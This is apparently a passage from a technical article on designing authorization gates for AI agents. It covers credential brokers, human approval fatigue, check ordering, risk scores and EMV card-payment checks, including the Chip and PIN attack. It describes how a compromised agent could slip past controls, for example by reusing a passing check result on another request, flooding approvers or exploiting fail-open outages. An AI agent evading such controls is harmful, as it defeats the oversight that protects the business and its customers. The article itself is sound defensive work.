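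The state witness addresses the change directly. The gateway takes a small snapshot *W* of the relevant records and stores

*w* = *H*(*C*(*W*(*t*, *x*))).

For B, the snapshot could hold the order's status, its version number and the amount already refunded. Just before paying, the gateway takes a new snapshot and compares the hashes. The hashes differ, so it pays nothing and returns the reason code `agent.precondition_failed`. The agent must run a new preflight, and the staff member must decide again with the current figures. The witness is optional in the protocol, and the core evaluation does not cover it.

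The shop has to choose what goes into the snapshot. If it includes the version number of the whole order, correcting a delivery note will cancel the approval, but a snapshot of only the order's status would miss the telephone refund. The order could also still change in the brief time between the last comparison and the payment. The shop can prevent this by locking the order, as it would for simultaneous refunds.

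### A broker that holds the credentials

All these checks work only if the agent has no other way to act. *Sovereign Assurance Boundary* and *Sovereign Execution Broker* (both He and Yu, 2026) describe a design in which agents that manage cloud systems hold no standing credentials for making changes. He and Yu both belong to OpenKedge, the project building the system.

The Assurance Boundary evaluates a proposal and issues a signed certificate. The certificate contains the exact change, a hash of the evidence for it, the policy version and a validity period. Any human approver signs both the change and the evidence hash, so nobody can reuse the approval for another change or after the evidence has changed. Some actions, such as deleting audit logs, can never receive a certificate.

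The Execution Broker then carries out the change. It verifies the signature and the period of validity, matches the request with the certificate, and reserves the certificate's nonce so that nobody can use it twice. It also makes four checks that a simple token lacks:

- **Revocation.** Each certificate carries the value that a global counter had when the Assurance Boundary issued it. Raising the counter during an incident cancels every outstanding certificate at once.
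- **Policy version.** If the policy has changed since the certificate was signed, the agent has to apply again.
- **Drift.** The broker compares the live system with the evidence and rejects the change if the relevant facts differ by more than a set tolerance.
- **Enforceability.** The broker refuses to proceed if neither the target system nor the broker's own software can enforce a restriction in the certificate.

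In He and Yu's example, an agent gets permission to open port 443 to an internal network. Somebody decommissions part of that network before the change runs, so the broker refuses to make the change. If every check passes, the broker obtains a temporary credential for that one change.

The broker added a median of 28 milliseconds to changes in Kubernetes and 137 milliseconds to changes in Amazon's cloud, where querying the live system took up 62% of the extra time. The broker rejected every request when He and Yu injected nine kinds of fault, 1,000 times each. They designed these tests themselves, and the results hold only if the target systems block changes from anything except the broker.

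With a drift tolerance of zero, the broker rejected 4.2% of requests in a simulated busy system, and even an edited description counted as drift. Revocation took up to 5.2 seconds to reach the broker, which refreshes its copy of the counter every five seconds. The broker checks for revocation before obtaining a temporary credential for Amazon's cloud, which lasts at least 15 minutes. Revocation therefore prevents new credentials but does not by itself cancel an existing one.

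### Human approval as a stage

When the gate escalates a request, the person deciding needs enough information to do so. For B, the staff member should see the amount, the destination and where it came from, the order's balance before and after, any recent refunds, and the reason for the escalation. The gate should generate this display from the canonical request and the shop's records, because an agent that has read a planted instruction could describe the refund misleadingly. Zhu and colleagues also require that an agent's credentials never be enough to approve a high-risk change.

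Many existing prompts fall well short of this. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that most approval prompts in commercial products show a raw command on a single line. A prompt for `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), which gives this example, examined 290 reports of agents damaging files. User review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 the user had switched to automatic approval, and 31 involved prompts that did not explain the effect.

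Better prompts may not be enough if people stop reading them. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reported that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. Most commands are probably harmless, so the figure alone does not prove carelessness. Stronger evidence comes from Anthropic's test with dangerous commands, in which, according to Hyrax, testers blocked only 143 of 1,053 (13.6%). The rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic used the results to justify replacing most prompts with its own automatic classifier, so it had an interest in the comparison.

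Other studies support this. Only 3 of the 16 participants in *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) reported reading permission prompts carefully, and 13 used "Always Allow" simply to dismiss them. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners said they became less careful over time and sometimes skipped review under time pressure.

This affects the shop's thresholds because the earlier calculation assumed that a $4 review always catches an improper refund, which made the review of B worth $4.80. If staff caught only 13.6% of improper refunds, the review would save 65 cents on average. Staff who review refunds for a living may do much better than programmers interrupted at work, but the shop would have to measure this, for example by adding known bad requests to the queue.

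The obvious remedy is to ask less often. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* cites Anthropic's report that running commands in a sandbox cut prompts by 84%. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) tested approvals tied to exact effects on AgentDojo's 97 ordinary tasks. With simulated approvers, the agent completed every task, with an average of 0.75 prompts per task. The study also simulated an attacker who floods an imperfect approver with requests. The attack always succeeded when requests were unlimited. With limits on pending requests and a lockout after denials, it still succeeded 45% to 60% of the time for most designs.

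Lasting permissions also reduce the number of prompts, and narrow ones are safer. In *Options, Not Clicks*, participants granted limited permissions 3.5 times as often when the software proposed a boundary, such as sending email only to addresses at one company. The ordinary "Always Allow" button gave the agent unrestricted use of the tool.

A request that nobody answers should expire and count as denied. If unanswered requests were approved by default, an attacker could submit a refund request on a Friday night and wait for it to go through. The gate needs one deadline for answering and another for using the approval, since the order may have changed after it was approved. OpenPort's drafts can be pending, confirmed, cancelled or failed, but have no expired state, so a shop using the protocol would have to add the first deadline itself.

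### When the decision service is down

A gate that fails closed blocks every action it controls when it breaks. He and Yu acknowledge that a broker outage blocks every change by every agent. For the shop, an outage delays refunds and annoys customers. For a company whose agents maintain its servers, it can prolong an emergency, because the agent that would undo a faulty update cannot act either. Spare copies of the gate reduce the risk, but they may all depend on the same database or revocation service.

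If the gate failed open instead, an attacker could get request C through by overloading it. Uchibeke lets operators choose to fail open during development or while moving to the new system, and the log records the choice. Failing open is easier to justify on a test system than on one that moves real money.

Exceptions that depend on the consequences are easier to justify. When the revocation service is unreachable, the Assurance Boundary design requires the broker to reject actions in its two highest permitted risk classes, but minor, reversible changes can continue. The shop could similarly keep a small set of rules on the payment server for use during outages. If these allowed refunds of up to $50 to the card on file and no more than 20 in total, an outage could cost the shop at most $1,000. The payment server would have to enforce the count itself, and an attacker must not be able to reset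 it by causing another outage.

Emergencies may also require a person to act without the usual checks. He and Yu's broker paper describes a "break-glass" procedure, in which an authorised operator signs an override and the system raises an alert. Their paper on the Assurance Boundary warns that overrides which bypass the boundary destroy the evidence needed to hold anyone accountable. It recommends sending emergency actions through the boundary with narrower permissions, short-lived certificates and a mandatory review afterwards.

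That works in an emergency unless the boundary itself has failed. The break-glass procedure has a similar weakness, because it relies on the broker to verify the operator's signature and carry out the override. If the broker is down, staff need separate credentials that work without it, stored where no agent can reach them.

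## Why the order of the checks matters

A request runs only if every stage lets it through. Zhu and colleagues express this for OpenPort, their gateway between agents and business software, as a conjunction, which is true only when all its parts are true:

Allow(*r*) = *p*<sub>1</sub>(*r*) ∧ *p*<sub>2</sub>(*r*) ∧ … ∧ *p*<sub>6</sub>(*r*).

The six parts test whether the credential is valid, the network address is acceptable, the sender is within its rate limit, the agent has permission for the tool, the policy accepts this use of the data, and the data belongs to the right organisation. The gateway tests them in that order and returns the reason code of the first one to fail, which is check number

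*i*\* = min{*i* : *p*<sub>*i*</sub>(*r*) is false}.

According to the specification, the order of the checks matters because it makes decisions predictable and testable. However, the first formula gives the same answer in any order.

### What stays the same

A check is pure if it reads the request and the recorded state but changes neither. If the shop's checks on the amount, the currency and the source of the destination are all pure, their order doesn't affect the result, even if the gate saves time by stopping at the first failure. Request C passes the first two checks and fails the third, so the gate denies it whichever check runs first. Request A passes all three in any order.

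A gate can stop at a denial, but it has to continue after an escalation because a later check may still forbid the action, and a ban overrides any need for approval. If the gate stopped at the first result other than "allow", it could send a forbidden refund to a member of staff for approval.

Some orders are impossible because one check needs another's output. OpenPort's network rules depend on which application sent the request, which the gateway identifies from the credential. In the refund example, origin verification can't look up the source of an argument until intake has identified the argument.

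### Reason codes and what they reveal

OpenPort checks the rate limit before it checks permission. An agent that sends refund calls too quickly and also lacks permission for the refund tool therefore receives the rate-limit code first, and the recommended response is to wait. It learns that it lacks permission only when it tries again. If the permission check ran first, the agent could give up immediately, but anyone with a stolen credential could test permissions as fast as the network allowed. OpenPort's reference software applies its limit of 240 requests a minute before any of the tool's own code runs.

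Reason codes can also give information to an attacker. If the gate looked up an order before authenticating the requester, it might return "no such order" for one guess and "not your order" for another. A stranger could then work out which order numbers exist. Authenticating first limits this probing to people with valid credentials, and using the same code for both cases removes the difference between the replies. The response time can still reveal how many checks a request passed, since a denial after one quick check arrives sooner than a denial after four.

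*If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (Millstone, Akidau and colleagues, 2026) describes a gate that is a simplified version of a system from Redpanda, the data company where the authors work. The published gate tells the agent only that a call has failed. This gives an attacker less information, but an honest agent can't tell whether to correct an argument, request permission or stop. OpenPort returns a specific code, but hides tools the agent isn't allowed to use and recommends removing sensitive details from error messages.

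### Counters and rewritten requests

Checks that update a counter are not pure, so the order in which they run can change later decisions. Suppose the customer behind request C follows the shop's advice and enters the account number in the form. The new request, for $180 to an unfamiliar account, scores 30 + 25 = 55 and goes to a member of staff. Now suppose that risk scoring ran before origin verification and recorded every request it scored as a refund on the customer's order. Request C would be recorded as a refund before the gate denied it. That record would add 20 points to the new request's score, and the gate would deny it with a total of 75. The gate can avoid this by scoring only requests that have passed origin verification, or by recording a refund only once the shop has paid it.

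The order matters within a single stage too. In Fernandez's compliance tests for the Agent Control Protocol, the gate scores each request before adding it to the count, so a rule that takes effect at three repetitions first affects the fourth request. If the gate counted first, the rule would first affect the third. For a shop that pays $160 at a time, scoring first could cost another $160.

OpenPort has a related rule that a denied request must not create a draft, which is a record that waits for approval. This prevents an attacker without permission from filling the staff's queue with requests that nobody should approve.

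A stage that rewrites a request can change what later stages decide. Suppose one stage caps refunds at $200 and another requires staff approval for refunds above $250. If the cap comes first, a $480 request is reduced to $200 and runs without approval. If the approval check comes first, the request goes to staff. The shop has to decide which result it wants and set the order to match.

### The cheapest order

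A gate that stops at the first denial saves the work of running the remaining checks. Suppose the shop runs four checks, and each rejects a fixed share of the requests that reach it.

| Check | Cost | Share rejected | Cost divided by share rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature | 0.1 ms | 2% | 5 ms |
| Permission | 1 ms | 5% | 20 ms |
| Source of each argument | 5 ms | 10% | 50 ms |
| Account history from an outside service | 50 ms | 20% | 250 ms |

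Every request pays for the first check, but only 98% reach the second, and so on. In the order of the table, the average cost is

0.1 + 0.98 × 1 + 0.98 × 0.95 × 5 + 0.98 × 0.95 × 0.90 × 50 = 47.6 ms.

In the reverse order, it is

50 + 0.80 × 5 + 0.80 × 0.90 × 1 + 0.80 × 0.90 × 0.95 × 0.1 = 54.8 ms.

The last column of the table gives the average time spent for each request the check rejects. Paranjape, Mandal and Sun (2026), in *Optimality of Sequential Filtering Under Independent Cost and Selectivity Models*, prove that running the checks in rising order of this figure minimises the average cost if the checks are independent. Consider two neighbouring checks, A and B, with costs *c*<sub>A</sub> and *c*<sub>B</sub> and probabilities *q*<sub>A</sub> and *q*<sub>B</sub> of rejecting a request. Running A first costs *c*<sub>A</sub> + (1 − *q*<sub>A</sub>)*c*<sub>B</sub>, and running B first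 costs *c*<sub>B</sub> + (1 − *q*<sub>B</sub>)*c*<sub>A</sub>. A should go first if

*c*<sub>A</sub>/*q*<sub>A</sub> ≤ *c*<sub>B</sub>/*q*<sub>B</sub>.

Swapping neighbours that break this rule never increases the cost, and repeated swaps lead to the best order.

A slower check should sometimes run first because it rejects more requests. If one check takes 4 ms and rejects 1% of requests, and another takes 5 ms and rejects 50%, starting with the faster one takes 8.95 ms on average, compared with 7 ms for the other order. Always putting the strictest check first can be slower still, as in the reversed example above. In 500 simulations with 50 checks each, Paranjape and colleagues found that running the fastest checks first consistently took somewhat longer than necessary, while running the strictest first gave erratic results and occasionally took much longer.

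For the shop, the saving is modest because 67% of requests pass all four checks and take 56.1 ms in any order. Rejected requests take an average of 30 ms in the best order and 52 ms in the reverse. The difference can be much larger during an attack. If somebody sends 1,000 requests with forged signatures every second, each second's requests take 0.1 seconds to process when the signature check comes first, but at least 50 seconds when it comes last, so the gate quickly falls behind.

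An early exit has a similar effect in the Agent Control Protocol. The gate checks for an active lockout before computing a score, so refusing a locked-out agent takes 78 nanoseconds, compared with 739 to 832 for a full evaluation. In one of Fernandez's tests, an agent alternated forbidden transfers with harmless reads. After three denials, the lockout blocked the remaining 495 of its 500 requests. About half of those were harmless reads that would each have scored 0 if the gate had evaluated them.

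The cost rule requires knowing how often each check rejects a request. *Ordering Selection Operators Using the Minmax Regret Rule* (2015) addresses the equivalent problem in database queries and describes it as solved only when the exact costs and rates are known. A gate's rejection rates may change whenever the shop adopts a new model or attackers change their methods.

The checks may also be related. A stolen login, for instance, might trigger both the permission check and the account history check. *Sequential testing problem* (Ünlüyurt, 2025) reviews work showing that finding the best order is then NP-complete, which means that no known method is both exact and fast for large numbers of checks. The same is true when arbitrary rules require some checks to come before others. With four checks, however, there are only 24 possible orders, so the shop can calculate the cost of each from its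 records. It would first have to run all four checks on a sample of requests, because stopping early leaves no results for the later checks.

The compute each check needs should decide the sequence only where security requirements allow more than one sequence. A lookup that reveals which order records exist belongs after authentication, even if it needs so little compute that it would otherwise run first.

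### How false denials add up

Each stage may also refuse some requests that the policy permits. If four independent stages each wrongly refuse 2% of the permitted requests that reach them, the share refused overall is

1 − 0.98<sup>4</sup> = 7.8%.

Reordering the stages doesn't change this total, but it does change which stage appears responsible. The first stage wrongly refuses 2% of all permitted requests and the last only 1.9%, because earlier stages have already refused some of them. The total does depend on whether the stages make the same mistakes. It is 2% if all four wrongly refuse the same requests, and 8% if no two wrongly refuse the same one.

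False denials become more likely as a task gets longer. If an agent makes ten permitted calls and the gate's mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one false denial is 55%. Some agents will recover by correcting the call or taking another route, but others will fail. To keep the gate's overall false denial rate at 2% per call, each of the four stages could wrongly refuse only about 0.5% of permitted calls.

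Allowing any request that passes three of a gate's four checks could reduce false denials, but this rule is unsuitable when each check guards against a different danger. Request C could pass every check except the one on where its destination came from, and the gate would then let the money go to the account in the document. Rules of this kind suit a machine that still works when one part fails, and Ünlüyurt describes efficient methods for ordering tests under them.

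### Parse first or verify first

A gate should verify who sent a request before acting on it, but it may have to parse the request to do so. The Agent Control Protocol requires the gate to verify the signature before interpreting the content, and to reject a request with an invalid signature without processing it. However, the signature covers a hash of the canonical JSON, as defined by RFC 8785. To compute that hash, the gate has to parse the text, sort the fields and write them out again. The parser therefore handles text from unverified senders, although the gate can wait until it has verified the signature to interpret the fields.

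Alternatively, the sender can sign the exact bytes it transmits and put the signature and key identifier in a header. The gate can then check the signature without parsing the body, so a malformed body from an unknown sender never reaches the parser. But if any program along the way reformats the JSON, the signature no longer matches. The gate still needs a canonical hash to recognise the same request when it is written differently.

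With either method, the gate can limit the size and nesting of the text before parsing it, and use a parser that rejects duplicate field names. It should look up values and fill in defaults only after checking the signature, because a lookup takes time and may reveal information. Intake therefore has one part before the signature check and one after. The sender signs what it wrote, while the gate decides on a request that also contains the values the gate filled in. These have separate hashes, and an approval or execution token has to contain the hash of the completed request.

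OpenPort avoids much of this problem because its credential is a token in the request's header, which the gateway can check without reading the body. The gateway can't use this token to detect changes to the body, so the protocol relies on an encrypted connection to protect it.

Pan and Hou validate the schema first, before any permission check. This makes sense in their business system, where the agent is part of the same software and a malformed call is more likely to be a mistake than an attack. The error message from a failed validation also reveals little, because everyone in a customer organisation can already see all of its tools, including those they may not run.

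### Three published orders

The three designs arrange their steps as follows. Fernandez modelled the Agent Control Protocol's sequence on the admission checks in Kubernetes.

| Step | OpenPort | Agent Control Protocol | Agent-First Tool API |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Check the credential | Check the agent's identity | Validate the schema |
| 2 | Apply network rules | Check the token for this kind of action | Check that the role may use the tool |
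| 3 | Apply rate limits | Apply the policy and compute the risk score | Check that the objects are within the caller's scope |
| 4 | Check permission for the tool | Allow, deny or escalate | Assess the risk |
| 5 | Apply policy to the data | Issue an execution token | Obtain approval if the risk is high |
| 6 | Check the organisation's boundary | Record the result in the ledger | Execute |
| 7 | Write the audit record | | |

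All three check permission for the tool or action before checking whether a person should approve the call, so staff don't have to review requests the agent had no right to make. Pan and Hou also separate permission for a tool from permission for an object. A store manager may be allowed to search for repair tickets, but only those of their own store. Checking permission for the tool takes a quick table lookup, while checking permission for the object requires examining the data.

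OpenPort's specification is not entirely consistent about the order of its checks. A later passage lists only authentication, tool permissions, policy and the organisation's boundary, omitting network rules and rate limits. Two developers who followed different passages could build gateways that allow the same requests but return different reason codes. If one developer left out the network and rate-limit checks, the gateways' decisions would differ as well.

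### Two roles for a risk score

In the Agent Control Protocol, the risk score is an input to authorisation. An agent with a valid identity and a valid token for the action is still denied if the score reaches 70. In the Agent-First Tool API, the risk check comes after the permission check and can only trigger extra approval. OpenPort is closer to the second approach. It turns most permitted changes into drafts for a person to review, and sets extra conditions before a high-risk tool may run automatically.

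Pan and Hou give each tool a base risk level of low (0), medium (1), high (2) or critical (3). The system adds one level each if the call affects more than ten items, handles more than five in a batch, crosses into another brand, overwrites published content or cannot be undone. It subtracts one level if the call affects a single item, and another if it stays within the caller's own store. A call that scores 2 or more requires approval. Using a low-risk tool to create 50 tickets in the caller's own store scores 0 + 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, so the call runs without approval. If the tickets cover several stores of the same brand, the deduction no longer applies, so the call scores 2 and needs approval.

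The deductions can also remove a safeguard. A call to a high-risk tool that irreversibly changes one item in the caller's own store scores 2 + 1 − 1 − 1 = 1, so it runs without approval unless the tool's registration separately requires it.

Over four weeks, Pan and Hou counted 23 needless increases in risk rating among 1,247 calls that changed data, or 1.84%. In one case, the system raised the rating of a head office manager's request because nobody had recorded that the manager's role covered several brands. The percentage is low partly because it also counts calls whose rating the system didn't raise. On average, the system raised the rating of 18.3% of calls that changed data. If that average applies to all 1,247, it raised about 228 ratings, and about one in ten of those increases was needless.

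A wrong score has different effects in the two roles. If the score can deny requests, too high a score blocks permitted work, as happened with Fernandez's $50 transfer. If it can only trigger approval, the same mistake wastes some staff time, but only the reviewer can stop a dangerous request that has passed the permission checks. For request D, the shop's present scheme denies $480 to a new account outright. If the score could only trigger approval, a member of staff could phone the customer and then release the money, or could approve the payment to a thief without looking closely. The shop's three score bands combine both roles.

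### Fixed stages with rules in any order

If a gate ranks rules by effect, with denial first, the order in which it reads them doesn't affect its decision. Millstone and colleagues prove a similar result for rules that also change the request or the response. Their gate works in three fixed stages: it decides whether the call may proceed, narrows the request before sending it, and filters the response before the agent sees it. An owner policy sets the most that any agent may do, and a separate agent policy can restrict a particular agent further. In the company's own trials, the gate reduced data exposures and forbidden actions.

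The theorem states that, for a given call, a given pair of policies and a fixed set of operations, the gate always produces the same plan, regardless of the order of the rules that apply. A plan consists of the decision, the narrowed request and the instructions for filtering the response. The proof relies on how the rules combine:

| What the rules restrict | Two example rules | Result in either order |
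|---|---|---|
| The decision | Permit; hold for approval | Hold for approval |
| The number of records | At most 100; at most 50 | At most 50 |
| Which records | Open orders; European orders | Open European orders |
| Which fields | Order, amount, email; order, amount, address | Order, amount |

Combining two rules gives the most permissive outcome that both allow, which mathematicians call their meet. The order and grouping of the rules therefore do not affect the final plan, and neither does repeating a rule.

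The stages themselves cannot move so freely. If the gate removed the field for the customer's region before filtering the orders by region, it could no longer tell which orders to keep. The theorem also depends on five conditions:

1. The platform establishes the agent's identity independently of the call's arguments, and every request and response passes through the gate in full.
2. The gate denies any call that no owner rule permits, and the policies, schema, credential and recorded state stay fixed while it makes the plan.
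3. Each operation keeps its meaning. If an agent asks for orders that are "open OR above $250" and the gate simply appends "AND European", many systems will return open orders from every region. The gate has to add brackets or deny the call.
4. The gate removes a field from a change only if leaving it out keeps the stored value as it was. It lowers or raises a number only in a direction known to be stricter, and never inserts a default value.
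5. The recorded state is trustworthy, and a call held for approval sends nothing. If two rules name different approvers or deadlines, the gate must have a fixed way to choose between them, or else refuse the call.

The fourth condition excludes some work that intake does in other designs, such as filling in missing values. A gate that does this has to do it before this theorem applies.

The theorem covers the plan but not the reason codes in the audit record. If two rules forbid a refund, the gate denies it whatever order it checks them in, but the rule named in the record may depend on that order. A company that wants stable reason codes therefore needs a fixed order for reporting, even if its decisions don't depend on it.

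Rules that rewrite free text do not, in general, have a meet. Suppose one rule hides all but the last four digits of any 16-digit card number, and another hides all but the first six. Neither is stricter, because each reveals digits that the other hides. If the first rule runs first, the text no longer contains 16 digits in a row, so the second rule changes nothing and the agent sees the last four digits. In the opposite order, the agent sees the first six.

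Millstone and colleagues solve the ordering problem by applying the rules for hiding text in a fixed sequence, regardless of the order in which they are supplied. A rule that hides a whole value overrides any that hide part of it, and the replacement text must not trigger another rule. The same text then always produces the same result, but adding a rule can still reveal something new. Suppose a company hides all but the last four digits of a card number, then adds a rule that leaves six other digits visible. If the fixed sequence applies the new rule first, the agent will see those six digits. Hiding the whole number prevents this if the pattern finds it, but the pattern may miss a number typed with an unexpected space, whatever order the rules run in.

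## Staged checks in payments, from chip cards to purchases by agents

Card payments have relied on staged checks for decades. When a customer inserts a chip card, the shop's terminal, the card and the bank that issued it can each stop the purchase. Most chip cards follow a standard called EMV, and EMVCo's *EMV 4.4 Book 3 Application Specification* (2022) specifies the checks. An EMV terminal usually records every problem it finds and then decides what to do about them together, whereas many gates designed for agents stop at the first failed check.

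### Recording problems in 40 bits

The terminal keeps its record in the Terminal Verification Results (TVR), a string of five bytes, or 40 bits. It sets every bit to 0 at the start. Most bits each stand for a particular problem, and the terminal changes a bit to 1 when it finds that problem.

The terminal then reads the card's data. If a mandatory item is missing or an item appears twice, the terminal ends the transaction immediately, much as a gate should reject JSON with a duplicate field name. Otherwise, it runs four groups of checks:

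| Group | What the terminal checks | Example of a problem it records |
|---|---|---|
| Offline data authentication | Whether the card and its data are genuine | Byte 1: "DDA failed" |
| Processing restrictions | Whether the card is in date and valid for this kind of purchase | Byte 2: "Expired application" |
| Cardholder verification | Whether the person paying is the cardholder | Byte 3: "PIN Try Limit exceeded" |
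| Terminal risk management | Whether the issuer should see this purchase | Byte 4: "Transaction exceeds floor limit" |

Offline data authentication uses digital signatures, so the terminal doesn't need to contact the issuer. The simplest method, SDA, authenticates only fixed data that the issuer wrote to the card. DDA also authenticates the card itself. CDA and XDA can also detect whether a device between the card and the terminal has altered certain data. The terminal chooses the highest-ranked method that both it and the card support, and records a problem if they share none.

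The card supplies an ordered list of methods for verifying the cardholder, such as a PIN or a signature, and the terminal works through the list until one succeeds or none remain. The terminal verification results (TVR) have separate bits for a broken PIN pad and for a customer who didn't enter a PIN. EMVCo advises that a customer who doesn't know a new PIN should skip PIN entry instead of guessing until the card locks. The issuer can then decide whether to accept the purchase without a PIN.

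After reading the card, the terminal may run the four groups of checks in almost any order, provided it finishes them before making its decision. CDA and XDA are partial exceptions because they need a signature that the card produces later. The order is flexible because each check records its result only in its own bits.

### Floor limits, random selection and velocity

Terminal risk management decides which purchases the issuer should see, even when nothing looks wrong. It has three parts.

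A terminal records a problem when a purchase is at or above the floor limit. To catch customers who split a purchase, it may also keep a log and add the new amount to the most recent logged purchase on the same card. With a floor limit of $100, this check catches two purchases of $60, which total $120, but misses three purchases of $40, because the terminal adds only the previous amount and the total never exceeds $80.

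Random selection can catch some of these smaller purchases. The payment system sets a basic percentage for small amounts and a higher one for amounts just below the floor limit. Between them, the chance rises in a straight line. Suppose the chance is 10% up to $20 and rises to 50% at $100. For a $40 purchase, it is

10 + (50 − 10) × (40 − 20) / (100 − 20) = 20%.

The chance that the terminal selects at least one of three such purchases is 1 − 0.8<sup>3</sup>, or about 49%.

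Under Fatmi's definition, random selection is deterministic only if the terminal treats the random number as part of the recorded state. Random selection means that a thief who knows every threshold still can't be sure of avoiding the issuer's check. A refund gate could use the same method by sending a small random sample of low-scoring refunds to staff and recording the random numbers. The shop could also use the sample to estimate how often those refunds were improper.

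Velocity checking limits how many purchases a card can make in a row without contacting the issuer. The card counts its transactions, and the terminal subtracts the count at the last online transaction from the current count. The terminal sets one bit if the difference exceeds a lower limit and another if it also exceeds an upper limit. If the issuer never put the limits on the card, the terminal skips the check. If the limits are present but the card doesn't supply the counts, the terminal sets both bits.

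### How a bitwise comparison declines a purchase

The terminal next compares the TVR with action codes, which have the same 40-bit layout. The issuer stores up to three codes on the card, and the acquirer (the shop's bank) stores up to three in the terminal. The terminal checks them in pairs, in a fixed order:

1. The denial codes list problems that lead to an immediate decline.
2. The online codes list problems that require the issuer's decision.
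3. The default codes list problems that lead to a decline if the terminal should contact the issuer but can't.

The test for an immediate decline is

TVR ∧ (issuer's denial code ∨ acquirer's denial code) ≠ 0,

where ∧ keeps a 1 only if both strings have a 1 in that position, and ∨ keeps a 1 if either has one.

Suppose a customer abroad tries to spend $120 with a card that is valid only in its home country. The terminal sets the fourth bit of byte 2 because the card does not permit the service, and the first bit of byte 4 because the amount exceeds the $100 floor limit. Suppose also that the issuer's denial code includes the fourth bit of byte 2 and the acquirer's is all zeros.

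| | Byte 1 | Byte 2 | Byte 3 | Byte 4 | Byte 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TVR | 00000000 | 00010000 | 00000000 | 10000000 | 00000000 |
| Issuer's denial code | 00000000 | 00010000 | 00000000 | 00000000 | 00000000 |
| Acquirer's denial code | 00000000 | 00000000 | 00000000 | 00000000 | 00000000 |
| Result | 00000000 | 00010000 | 00000000 | 00000000 | 00000000 |

The result contains a 1, so the terminal declines the purchase. The high amount alone might have sent the purchase to the issuer, but the terminal checks the denial codes first, so the issuer never receives the request.

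This arrangement separates finding a problem from deciding how serious it is. Two banks can respond differently to an expired card by storing different codes, without any change to the terminal's software. The terminal may run checks whose results no longer matter, so EMVCo lets it compare the codes as soon as it records a problem and stop if the result is already a decline.

If the issuer's online and default codes are missing, the terminal treats every bit in them as 1. Any recorded problem then sends the purchase to the issuer, or leads to a decline if the issuer is unreachable. However, a criminal could make a fake card whose codes are present but contain only zeros, so that no problem would trigger either response under the issuer's codes. EMVCo strongly recommends that the acquirer's codes cover failed authentication, so that a fake card cannot supply the whole policy.

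The terminal requests one of three cryptograms, which are short codes that the card computes with a secret key. One stands for approval, one for a request to the issuer and one for a decline. The card can return the type requested or a stricter one, so it can return a decline when the terminal requested approval. If it returns a more permissive type, the terminal treats this as an error and ends the transaction.

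### The issuer's decision

When a purchase goes online, the terminal sends an authorisation request through the acquirer and the card network to the issuer. The request contains standard fields, such as the card number, amount, currency and merchant, along with the card's cryptogram. The EMV Migration Forum (2013), an industry group, explains that this cryptogram lets the issuer verify both the card and the message. The issuer knows the key inside the card but the shop does not, so a dishonest shop can't produce a valid cryptogram.

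EMV doesn't specify how the issuer reaches its decision. The issuer typically checks that the account is open and has enough money or credit, applies its own rules, and computes a fraud score by comparing the purchase with the customer's past spending and with known fraud. A high score can lead the issuer to decline the purchase even if every check at the terminal succeeded.

The issuer returns an approval or a decline with a response code. Card programmes can also record their own reasons for declines. Stripe's *Issuing authorization rules*, a guide for companies that issue cards through Stripe, says that a decline under one of a company's own rules carries the reason `rule_blocked`. The company can then see how many authorisations each rule has blocked and replace rules that perform badly.

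The issuer may add its own cryptogram, which lets the card verify that the response is genuine. The terminal then requests a final cryptogram from the card, which can still decline even if the issuer has approved.

### The Cambridge finding: a result that nobody had tied to the next stage

*Chip and PIN is Broken* (Murdoch, Drimer and colleagues, 2010) demonstrated a flaw in this system that let a criminal with a stolen card pay in a shop without knowing the PIN. The system then covered more than 730 million cards.

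In many purchases, the card itself checks the PIN and sends the result to the terminal. This result was not cryptographically tied to the rest of the transaction, so a device between the card and the terminal could make the terminal record a successful PIN check while the card recorded a purchase without one.

Each device then followed its own rules correctly. The TVR didn't expose the mismatch because its PIN bits record only failures, and the terminal had found none. The issuer could have compared the terminal's record with the card's, but only if it knew the comparison was necessary. Schneier (2010), in *Man-in-the-Middle Attack Against Chip and PIN*, quotes Ross Anderson, one of the Cambridge researchers, as explaining that many issuers didn't make such checks because several layers of specifications set options and rules, but none was responsible for listing the checks issuers needed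 to make. Murdoch told Silicon UK, in *Chip And PIN Is 'Broken', Researchers Claim*, that the team had tested cards from most major UK banks and found all of them vulnerable.

The false record could also affect who paid for the fraud. In the researchers' attack, the receipt wrongly showed that the terminal had verified the PIN, so a bank could have used it as evidence against the customer. The researchers, quoted in Outside the Beltway's *"Chip and PIN" System Has a Gaping Security Hole*, regularly heard from fraud victims whose banks had refused to refund them. They thought the flaw might explain some of these cases, although they had not proved it.

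A refund gate could have a similar flaw. Suppose origin verification checks request A and returns "pass", which travels through the agent's program to the next stage. A compromised agent could attach that result to request C. To prevent this, origin verification can sign its result together with the hash of the request, as an execution token does for the final decision. The signature may be unnecessary if all the stages run inside one protected program that the agent can't alter. The gate's log should also record which check succeeded and how, because an empty list of failures can mean somebody evaded the check.

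### The EU exemption: a limit that depends on results

For online payments, EU law generally requires strong customer authentication, in which the customer proves their identity in at least two independent ways, such as with a password and a phone. A bank or other payment provider can skip this step when it judges a payment to be low-risk, but only if its measured fraud rate is low enough. The European Commission's *Annex to the Commission Delegated Regulation* (2017) sets the highest permitted rates:

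| Largest payment the provider may exempt | Card payments | Credit transfers |
|---|---|---|
| €100 | 0.13% | 0.015% |
| €250 | 0.06% | 0.01% |
| €500 | 0.01% | 0.005% |

To exempt card payments of up to €500, a provider must lose no more than €1 in every €10,000 to fraud. It must also analyse each payment in real time and find no warning signs, such as abnormal spending. The exemption isn't available above €500.

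The lower fraud rates permitted at higher payment ceilings help offset the larger amounts. If fraud occurred at exactly the permitted rate, the expected loss would be 13 cents on a €100 payment, 15 cents on €250 and 5 cents on €500. The permitted rates for credit transfers, which send money directly from one account to another, are between half and about one-ninth of those for cards.

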